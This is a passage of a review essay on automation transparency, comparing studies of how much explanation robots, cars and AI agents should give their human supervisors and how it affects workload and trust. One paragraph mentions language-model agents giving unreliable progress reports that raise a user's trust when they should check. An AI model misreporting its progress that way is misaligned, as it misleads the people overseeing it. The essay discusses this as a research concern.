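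Vogl and colleagues combined ten measures of workload and found a significant difference between the displays (p = 0.002), which they interpret as higher workload with the panel. The table shows averages across the sessions with each display. The researchers reversed the signs of the performance scores for their analysis, but the table shows the original signs, so a higher score means better performance.

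| Measure | Without panel | With panel | Significant difference? |
|---|---|---|---|
| NASA-TLX workload rating | 61.4 | 61.0 | No |
| Workload rating during the task (1 to 10) | 5.2 | 5.3 | No |
| Increase in pupil size from rest | 9.3% | 5.6% | No |
| Multitasking efficiency | 0.63 | 0.80 | Yes |
| Warning-light score | 65.2 | 67.5 | Yes |

The pilots rated their workload almost the same with and without the panel. Only the two performance measures differed significantly, and the published averages for both were better with the panel. But the researchers write that the panel made multitasking and monitoring worse.

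The situation awareness results have a similar problem. The researchers write that hiding the panel improved both pilots' understanding of the current situation and their prediction of what would happen next. Pilots did understand the current situation better without the panel, scoring 0.78 on average compared with 0.70 with it. But they predicted what would happen next much better with the panel, scoring 0.63 compared with 0.29 without it.

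Either the published averages or the stated conclusions must be wrong. The error may come from the method the researchers used to combine the measures, which produces scores whose positive and negative ends are arbitrary, making it easy to confuse high workload with low. The experiment is therefore poor evidence on whether a permanent display overloads pilots or helps them. The recommendation to show explanations on demand may still be sensible, but it needs better evidence.

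### Two meta-analyses

Extra reading is easier to justify if it improves performance, but two meta-analyses reached different conclusions about performance. A meta-analysis combines the results of separate studies into an average effect, usually measured in standard deviations. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 moderate and 0.8 large.

A meta-analysis by Sargent, Walters and Wickens (2023) found large benefits from transparency. According to Short, introducing or increasing transparency reduced error rates by 0.99 and increased trust by 0.81 and dependence on the automation by 0.45. Pharmer and colleagues, one of whom co-wrote the meta-analysis, report that it also found a medium-sized improvement in speed.

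Transparency reduced errors by 1.02 in routine work but by only 0.44 when people had to recover from an automation failure. It increased dependence on the automation by 0.22 in routine work and by 0.92 during failures. Relying more on automation when it fails may put people in danger, although people in these studies still made fewer errors with transparency.

Rajabiyazdi (2023), in *How Machine Learning Transparency Affects Decision Making*, was much less optimistic, finding "little evidence that automation transparency is a generalizable principle". One of the analyses pooled ten studies of task performance. In *Meta-analysis of Automation Transparency*, Rajabiyazdi explains that these studies do not justify concluding that transparency improves performance on average. This does not show that transparency has no effect on performance.

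The two projects selected their studies differently. Sargent and colleagues covered 81 studies. According to Pharmer and colleagues, the forms of transparency they identified included the raw data behind advice, the system's confidence and instructions about its algorithm. Rajabiyazdi accepted only randomised experiments in uncertain and vulnerable situations, and each had to test the effect of adding one type of information, two types, or more than two. Forty-six experiments qualified, and 30 of them measured task performance. Grouping the experiments by the number of types added made each analysis more consistent but left it with fewer studies.

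The difference in the number of studies could explain much of the disagreement. Suppose the average benefit is 0.4, and individual studies' results vary around it with a standard deviation of 0.7. Ten studies averaging exactly 0.4 would give a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly −0.03 to 0.83, which includes zero. Eighty-one such studies would give an interval of about 0.25 to 0.55. A researcher with 81 studies would therefore report a benefit that a researcher with ten could not confirm, even though the average benefit was the same in both cases.

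Both might also be useful to a designer. If most of that variation came from real differences between systems, about a quarter of new systems would perform worse with the added information, even though the average effect is positive. Rajabiyazdi distinguishes this average effect from what would happen in a new system.

The result also depends on which outcome researchers measure. Suppose a fuller display raises the number of correct decisions from 80 to 86 in 100, but each decision takes 14 seconds instead of ten. Researchers would find an improvement if they counted errors, but a fall from 4.8 to 3.7 if they counted correct decisions per minute. The choice of outcome can't be the whole explanation here, since Sargent and colleagues found that people were faster as well as more accurate.

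Missing studies could bias either result. Experiments that find a benefit may be easier to publish, which would make the average benefit look too large. Rajabiyazdi had not yet assessed this risk or the quality of the studies, and some papers lacked the statistics needed to pool their results.

Rajabiyazdi's meta-analysis does not settle the question of workload either, because Rajabiyazdi had not yet pooled the results of the roughly two dozen selected experiments that measured it. In Rajabiyazdi's own experiment, 24 chemical engineering students used a machine-learning aid to help them judge whether parts of a hydraulic system needed replacing. The aid explained its advice with a graph of the most important factors, a set of decision rules, or both. The experiment found no reduction in workload, and no evidence that the explanations improved the students' trust, their performance or their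 decisions about relying on the aid.

### Why measures of workload disagree

Ratings, eye movements and response times measure different things, so their results can differ without any of them being wrong. The squad robot's display is probably an example. People looked at the fuller version for longer but, in what seems to be the same experiment, did not rate their workload any higher. Someone can spend longer reading a clear display without finding it difficult.

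Ratings are the most direct way to find out how demanding a task felt, but people usually give them afterwards. If the soldier is overloaded for 20 seconds at the gully and comfortable for the rest of an hour, a single rating may not show the overload. Asking during the task would help, but each question interrupts the work. The army pilots had to answer one every 30 seconds while doing four other things.

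Workload ratings also may not reveal differences between displays when a task is too easy. In *Investigating the Impact of Augmented Reality Instruction Modes*, people assembled eight wires with three kinds of visual instructions. All three groups rated their workload near the bottom of the scale, which left little room for a difference to appear. The result doesn't show that the three kinds of instructions would be equally demanding in a harder job.

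Eye measures spare researchers from having to ask questions, but the results still need interpreting. A person may look at a warning for a long time because it is important, confusing or badly printed. Pupil size is also ambiguous, even when the screen's brightness is constant. *Comparing Eye-Tracking Metrics with the Driver Activity Load Index* describes an experiment with the video game Pong in which players' pupils were widest at moderate difficulty and narrower when the game was easier or harder. If a soldier's pupils narrowed after a display was added, a researcher couldn't tell from that alone whether the soldier was coping better or had stopped trying.

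Response time doesn't show whether a person is confused or checking carefully. It also leaves out work that continues after the decision, such as watching the robot to make sure it comes out of the gully.

The navigators did not report a higher workload when they took longer to understand the system's reasoning, and a soldier might not either. But if a soldier spends four extra seconds reading the robot's reasons, he or she can't watch the treeline during that time. Giving people a second task, such as watching for threats, would show what they miss while reading.

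## Does the right amount depend on the task, the person and experience?

Spending four seconds reading a display is much riskier for a soldier crossing open ground than for one resting behind a wall. Some designers still look for one default display that works well enough everywhere. Vogl and colleagues lean this way, advising designers to hide the automation's details by default and show them only in selected phases of a flight or when the pilot asks. Other designers think that no fixed amount of information can suit every situation. *What Is My Robot Thinking?* recommends matching the richness of a display to the task, because most people preferred the rich display for shelving and the sparse one for sorting.

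A fixed display has advantages that comparing preferences won't reveal. The soldier learns where to find the battery level and how long it takes to read, and a blank space always means the same thing. If the display changes with the situation, a missing forecast might mean nothing is wrong, the robot has classed the soldier as busy, or the forecasting software has crashed. A changing display must therefore improve decisions enough to make up for being harder to learn.

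### A robot arm that fetches blocks

San Martin, Kildal and Lazkano (2025), in *An analysis of the role of different levels of exchange*, had 24 people build small buildings out of blocks with the help of a robot arm. Participants had pillars within reach but had to get bridges and triangles from the robot. They wore a headset that tracked their gaze and displayed images over the real scene. When a participant looked at a block for about 0.6 seconds, the system treated it as the one they wanted. If it was one of the robot's blocks, the arm pushed it closer.

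Each participant used three versions of the system, in an order that varied from person to person. They had to place at least six blocks each time and could add as many more as they liked.

| Version | What the participant got | Blocks placed | Time between blocks | Rated understanding of the situation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | A tone when the system had identified a block | 9.0 | Between the other two | 5.33 |
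| Sound and picture | Also the name of the block they were looking at, and an image of the one identified | 10.9 | 11.4 s | 6.67 |
| Sound, picture and prompt | Also a request to accept or reject before the robot fetched a block | 10.4 | 16.1 s | 6.33 |

Adding the picture helped on every measure in the table. The tone signaled only that the system had identified something, and 17 of the 24 participants expressed mistrust of that version in interviews. But San Martin and colleagues did not measure trust with a questionnaire or test whether the picture helped people catch wrong guesses.

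The prompt gave people more to read, but it also gave them control over the robot's movement and required them to look at a button for two seconds to accept. People's slower pace with the prompt is therefore not evidence that extra information slows people down. Ten participants thought the prompt unnecessary for this task, but 18 commented favourably on the safety it would offer in dangerous work.

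The answer could reverse if mistakes had more serious consequences. Suppose, hypothetically, that the system picks the wrong block 5 per cent of the time and the prompt lets people stop every mistake. Over 100 requests, the prompt takes 200 seconds and prevents five mistakes, so it saves time only if each mistake would waste more than 40 seconds. Fetching the wrong block might waste only ten, but if a mistake could crush someone's hand, preventing it would matter more than saving time. San Martin and colleagues conclude that the level of control should vary with the safety requirements of the task, but that the system should always show what it has understood. Their participants never did a dangerous task, so the case for using the prompt in dangerous tasks depends on what people imagined they would want.

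### A car that slows for no visible reason

Tanevska, Winkle and Castellano (2025), in *Information vs situation*, asked 206 people online to imagine themselves in a self-driving car. They looked at still images of the view over the dashboard and read a description of each scene. Half saw only a navigation screen and the car's speed. The other half saw all the data the car was processing, along with its recommended action.

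Everyone went through two short stories. The table shows where trust was significantly higher with the fuller display.

| Scene | Highway | Suburbs |
|---|---|---|
| First | Ordinary driving: no difference | Ordinary driving: no difference |
| Second | Another car cuts in dangerously: higher trust | The car slows to 20 km/h on an empty street: higher trust |
| Third | The car resolves the danger by braking hard: higher trust | A school comes into view: no difference |
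| Average | Higher trust | No significant difference |

In both places, the fuller display made no measurable difference until something unexpected happened. That favours an event-triggered display that stays brief during ordinary driving and expands when the car does something the driver can't explain. The driver might get the same reassurance with much less to read.

The suburban story also suggests when such a display could go back to showing less. Once the school was visible, people with the basic display could see why the car had slowed, and their trust recovered. By the same reasoning, the scouting robot would keep the reason for a detour on the screen until the soldier can see the soft ground, instead of removing it after a fixed number of seconds.

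Tanevska and colleagues did not test a display that appears only when something happens. People who had the full information during the surprise had also had it in the quiet first scene, and may have used that time to learn where everything was. A dense panel that first appeared as another car cut in might be much harder to use. A third group, with the basic display in the first scene and the full one from the second, would show whether the early information mattered.

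The differences were small. If one person were picked at random from each group in the second suburban scene, the one with the fuller display would report higher trust about 61% of the time, counting ties as half. The highway average is also less certain than its published p-value of 0.0017 suggests. The other p-values appear to come from one-sided tests, and in such a test with 206 people, the reported effect size corresponds to a p-value of about 0.017. The researchers did not directly test whether the display's effect differed between the two roads.

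The car also behaved correctly in both stories, so the extra trust was deserved. If a car failed to detect the school, it would not slow down, and a display that adds detail only after unexplained braking would stay brief.

### Speaking now, later or not at all

An event may still be a poor moment to interrupt someone. Hamid, Li and Liang (2026), in *When2Talk*, compared two rules for when a fully automated car should speak to its passenger. Under one, it spoke at every event. Under the other, it spoke at once, waited 20 seconds or stayed silent, depending on how important the event was and what the passenger was doing. Events announced under both rules used the same recording, so this is one of the few experiments to vary timing while keeping the wording the same.

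The 41 participants rode in virtual reality and rated each event from 1 to 7. Each pair of figures in the table shows the result for speaking at every event first, then the result for the selective rule.

| Event | Passenger's activity | Selective rule | Appropriateness | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian crossing | Watching the road | Silent | 4.66, 4.46 | 4.71, 2.39 |
| Roadworks | Watching the road | Silent | 4.37, 4.61 | 3.85, 2.51 |
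| Emergency vehicle | Phone task with breaks | Immediate | 6.05, 6.07 | 5.88, 5.93 |
| Later arrival time | Phone task with breaks | Delayed | 4.17, 5.20 | 3.98, 4.22 |
| Blocked drop-off point | Watching a video | Delayed | 4.05, 5.00 | 5.10, 4.78 |
| Slight slowdown | Watching a video | Silent | 3.68, 5.20 | 3.56, 2.44 |

When a message was delayed, people found it more appropriate and less of an interruption, and no less useful. Ratings of usefulness fell significantly in all three cases where no message was given, although it is hard to know what people meant when they rated the usefulness of a message they never heard.

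Passengers could see the pedestrian but couldn't tell whether the car had detected the pedestrian too. One participant valued a message about the emergency vehicle because it "confirms that the car noticed the event too". Passengers' pupils also widened more when the car stayed silent in the two road-watching cases. They may have been working harder to judge whether it had noticed, though pupil size alone can't establish that. Similarly, a soldier who can plainly see a ditch doesn't need the robot to describe it, but would know from a short acknowledgement that there is no need to step in.

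Delaying a message by 20 seconds makes more sense for a new arrival time than for a detour that has already begun. Hamid and colleagues chose the response to each event by hand before the experiment, so a real car would still need to detect what its passenger was doing and estimate how long the news would stay useful. The passengers also had no decisions to make, so their ratings don't show whether better timing would help someone supervise a robot.

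### Other tasks and short deadlines

People may use a full display differently when they have a second task. Tatasciore, Bowden and Loft (2023), in *Do concurrent task demands impact the benefit of automation transparency?*, gave people the vehicle task described earlier, with and without simultaneous other work. A fuller display helped people use the advice more accurately when they had only the vehicle task. When they also had other work, people with the fuller display trusted the adviser more, decided faster and were more inclined to agree with it.

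That pattern is worrying for the soldier watching a treeline. A busy person may see that the adviser has reasons and agree without checking them. If so, the display saves time because the person skips the check it was meant to support.

Tatasciore and Loft (2024), in *Can increased automation transparency mitigate the effects of time pressure*, gave participants either 25 or 12 seconds for each decision. With 12 seconds, they used the automation's advice less accurately and reported more workload. A fuller display improved accuracy, trust and usability, but it did not offset the harm from time pressure.

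A fuller display can still be the better choice when time is short, even if it doesn't reduce the harm done by hurrying. Suppose, with invented numbers, that it raises correct decisions from 80 to 85 in 100 with the long deadline, and from 72 to 77 with the short one. The short deadline reduces correct decisions by eight in 100 with either display, but people using the fuller one still make five more correct decisions in 100 under that deadline.

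The two experiments' results may differ because people facing only a deadline can give the display their full attention for 12 seconds, while a second task divides their attention. A soldier under fire has both a deadline and a second task, and perhaps three seconds instead of 12. Neither experiment shows that a full display would still help in that situation. A designer might do better to put the most decisive fact first, in case someone reads only one line.

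### Who benefits from more detail

People also differ in how much they benefit from the same display. *The benefits of automation transparency are dependent on human attention control capacity* (2025) describes an experiment with the vehicle task and three levels of transparency. Attention control is the ability to focus on what matters and ignore distractions. People with higher attention control used the advice more accurately when transparency increased, but people with lower attention control did not benefit.

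An average can hide such a difference. If skilled users make up half the group and make eight more correct decisions in 100 with a fuller display, while the other half make no more than before, the average gain is four, which matches neither half. A designer who tested the display only on skilled volunteers would wrongly expect everyone to gain eight.

The researchers mention selection, training and interface design as possible responses. Selection is the simplest of these for a drone control room, where an employer can test applicants and choose those who cope well with dense displays. It is less practical for an infantry squad, whose members must be good at many other things. A morning test may also poorly predict how well a tired soldier will concentrate that night.

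Training might help by letting people read the display faster. The benefit that Tatasciore and colleagues found only in the last block of one experiment hints at this, but it doesn't show that practice would close the gap between people with different levels of attention control.

The experiment found that people with lower attention control gained nothing from the extra information, but not that it harmed them. This result supports making the useful part easier to find, as RoboLeader's short reason seems to have done, but it isn't enough to justify removing the extra information.

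People's existing trust also affects how much they want to hear. In the When2Talk experiment, Hamid and colleagues found that people who already trusted automated vehicles tended to trust the car's communication decisions more under the selective rule than under the other one (r = 0.72). Based on the published figures, someone whose initial trust was one standard deviation above average would be expected to rate the selective rule about 1.1 points higher than the other rule, and someone one standard deviation below average would rate it about 1.1 points lower. These differences cancelled out, so average trust was almost identical under the two rules (4.95 and 4.96).

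A designer could let people choose how much information the car gives them, so that confident people get less and nervous people get more. Both groups would probably like this, but it could make their trust less well calibrated. Someone who trusts the car too much would choose to hear little, and so would miss the information most likely to correct that excess trust.

Similar differences appeared in a small workshop that Tanevska and colleagues held before their online study. Some participants wanted the car to communicate explicitly only in an emergency. Others wanted to be able to see at any moment how it was interpreting the scene, and considered this crucial to trusting it. Some suggested a display that could show more or less information.

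The online study is a reason to consider the person and the situation separately. People who trusted the car more on the highway also tended to trust it more in the suburbs (a correlation of 0.62). How much of the driving they would leave to the car depended heavily on the road, and the correlation between the two settings was much weaker (0.34). A display set once to suit a person's general trust would therefore miss much of what determines when that person takes over.

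### Less detail as the robot proves reliable

People new to working with a robot may need explanations that experienced partners find tiresome. The best recent evidence on this comes from software agents that use language models to carry out requests in several steps. These agents are designed to tell the user very different amounts. The programming tool Cursor works almost silently and gives details on request, while Manus, a general-purpose agent, reports each step.

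Kirmayr, Wennmacher and colleagues (2026), in *What Are You Doing?*, tested two versions of an in-car assistant with 45 people in a stationary car. A typical request was to navigate to someone whose address was in an email and add a charging stop if the battery would run low. One version acknowledged the request and then said nothing until it gave a full answer. The other reported its planned steps and each result as it worked, in speech and on a screen. Participants used each version while just sitting in the car and while keeping a simulated car in its lane.

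People found the assistant much faster with the progress messages (d = 1.01). They also had a better experience (0.54), trusted it more (0.38) and reported slightly less task load (−0.26). These benefits held in both settings and for longer and shorter tasks. The silent version gave a comprehensive answer at the end, so much of the difference was in when people received information. A long silence may be tiring because people keep wondering whether the assistant has understood them.

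These results concern how people felt about the messages, but a progress message can be wrong. *The Unreliable Progress Bar* (2026) examines whether language-model agents can report their progress reliably throughout a task. If an agent says it has found the right address but has actually found an old one, the message may raise the person's trust just when they should check.

In interviews, participants told Kirmayr and colleagues that they wanted plenty of detail at first and less as the assistant proved reliable. They wanted the detail to return for new, ambiguous or high-stakes requests, and they wanted a simple way to override the assistant's choice. These are predictions about how they would feel after long use, as the researchers did not follow people through weeks with the assistant to see whether they came to prefer less.

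Few researchers have followed people over time as they work with a robot or any other system. Kargarnovin, Hernandez and colleagues (2026), in *From testbeds to high-stakes work*, reviewed 104 studies of people working with AI, including robots, and called for more research that follows teams over time and in real working conditions. There is therefore little evidence on how a partner's needs change with experience, and most of it is about what people say they want.

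Some developers already treat the amount of narration as a user preference. *Why Bother Me Again?* (2026), a test of how well personal software agents remember their users' preferences, includes a setting for progress reports. At "full narration", the agent must give one sentence for every step and another at the end. Remembering this choice saves the user from repeating it, but a preference formed during easy tasks may not suit a hard one. For another setting, the test sensibly counts a reply as a failure if it hides a major risk, whatever style the user prefers. A scouting robot could likewise let the soldier turn off routine reports but not a warning that a bridge might not hold.

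Even if experienced partners want less information, giving them less may not be safe. A good record may make people check less carefully, as Gegoff and colleagues suggested, and a display that shows less as the record improves would also give them less to check with. But removing information that people have stopped reading may do little harm, and it would make a rare warning easier to notice.

A good record is also weaker evidence than it seems. After 50 correct detours in a row, a robot could still have an error rate of almost 6 per cent, because a robot with that error rate has about a one in 20 chance of completing 50 detours without a mistake. If all 50 were on open ground, they are almost no evidence about how it will do in woodland. A robot that reduced its explanations after those detours should therefore restore them when it reaches woodland.

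Kirmayr and colleagues' participants similarly asked for detail to return in new or high-stakes situations. High stakes are the easier trigger to build, because a designer can list dangerous actions in advance, such as crossing a road or entering a building. Novelty is harder to detect, because a robot that mistakes a shadow for an ordinary ditch has nothing to indicate that the scene is unfamiliar.

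To test whether less detail is safe, researchers could have people work with the same robot for several weeks. Half would keep the full display, and the other half would see less detail as the robot succeeded. The robot would then start making mistakes in a new kind of terrain. If both groups stopped equally many wrong detours, the shorter display would have saved attention without reducing safety. If the second group stopped fewer, their satisfaction with the shorter display would have contributed to the detours they missed.

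A system that adjusts itself over a long period has a further difficulty, because its own messages influence the behaviour it learns from. *Human-Aware Agentic Driving* (2026) gives the example of a car that approaches unfamiliar roadworks and asks its driver to pause a film and look ahead. The driver glances up and replies, "I'm ready", which may show understanding or only compliance. After many such replies, the car might learn to give this driver only brief prompts. But brief prompts give the driver little to respond to, so the replies would probably remain just as ambiguous.
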